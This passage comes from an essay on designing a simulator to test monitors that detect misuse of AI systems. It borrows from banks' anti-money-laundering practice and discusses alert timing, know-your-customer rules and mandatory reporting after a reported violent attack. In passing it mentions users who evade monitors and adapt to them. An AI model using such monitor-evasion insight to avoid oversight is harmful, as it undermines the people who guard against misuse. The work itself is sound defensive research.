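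Unlike most banks, AI providers can read what a user wants and stop an answer before the user receives it. This makes the timing of alerts important, so the simulator can record when each alert came as well as whether it came. An alert after the third of 12 steps might stop a campaign, while one after the twelfth only helps investigators.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* has a useful timing rule that gives credit only if the first alert comes between the AI agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harmful goal. Most of the badly timed alerts on split tasks came too early, often during preparation. If a monitor assesses users, an early alert could reflect real signs of misuse or a lucky guess. A simulator can test this by including innocent users who make the same first few requests for ordinary reasons and then stop. If the monitor flags these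 users as often as offenders, its early alerts don't distinguish between the two groups.

The benchmark's treatment of refusals would have to change, however. If an agent refuses at the first harmful step, the benchmark counts any alert raised by then as a false positive, because no harm followed. With most of the AI models tested, monitors that focused on the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these records. But a user who asks for help with an attack is still an offender even if the model refuses, so an account-level monitor may be right to raise the alert.

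Misuse may take longer to confirm when there are no victims to report it. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* points out that laundering has no direct victims, so it can go undetected for longer than crimes such as card fraud. People who lose money in an AI-assisted fraud may complain, which could give the provider labels that don't come from its own monitor. A weapons project may have no victims until it succeeds. The tester should therefore set a different label delay for each kind of campaign.

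### Borrowing the rules as well as the tests

Some people want AI companies to take on banks' duties too. Under an early proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), companies that rent computing power to AI developers would have to identify their customers, as banks must, and report high-risk ones to the US government. It drew on the history of such rules in finance, but it covered the development of powerful models and left other misuse to other safeguards.

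BlueDot Impact describes how the idea could apply to people who use AI systems with dangerous capabilities. A company could verify their identities, ask what they intend to do, watch for suspicious patterns and send reports to the police. The disadvantages include cost, barriers for some users, and the privacy risk of attaching a verified name to possibly very personal conversations. In the simulator, identity checks would mainly make it harder to replace an account and easier to link accounts.

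Two attacks have made the question of reporting more urgent. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes both. After OpenAI found that the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning, it set up a system to alert its investigators to worrying conversations. In June 2025 the system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had discussed gun violence. OpenAI considered telling the police but found no credible, imminent plan, and banned the account. In early 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in British Columbia.

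Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told the newspaper that police should decide which threats are credible and that AI companies should have to file suspicious activity reports, as banks do. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, disagreed, arguing that a company required to investigate for the government might become its agent, and its searches could then violate the US Constitution. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police.

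Court rulings offer a partial answer to Zadig. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, notes that US appeals courts have upheld the duty to report child sexual abuse material because the law doesn't require companies to look for it. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction and the government still needed legal process to get the records. But a company that must report only what it finds has a reason to stop looking. Conversations with an AI system also reveal more than bank records do, so courts might require stronger protections. De Mello Barreto suggests scanning only for signs of catastrophic misuse and deleting the data after a set period. The case for some central reporting is that a banned user can move to another company's model.

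In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab objects to comparing AI companies with banks at all. Judging whether someone will become violent depends on facts such as psychiatric history and access to weapons. An AI company sees only fragments of language, and plenty of people write crime fiction or vent their anger. A specialist agency that screened the reports, as Canada's financial intelligence agency does for banks, would still have only those fragments. Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with the police and health professionals.

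This is a good argument against treating a conversation as proof of intent, but the British Columbia case doesn't support it as well as Diab suggests. The police knew about the mental-health crises and the guns in the home, and OpenAI had the conversations. A report might have given the police both, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

The protocol doesn't require any of these duties, and testing on simulated users exposes nobody's conversations. The protocol could help determine how many mistaken reports a duty would produce. Suppose reviewers in the example report 90% of the offenders and 5% of the innocent users they examine. The reviewers send 180 correct reports and 40 mistaken ones before the evaders adapt, and 36 correct reports and 48 mistaken ones afterwards. If fear of penalties then leads reviewers to report every offender and half of the innocent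 users, they send 40 correct reports and 480 mistaken ones, so only one report in 13 concerns a real offender.
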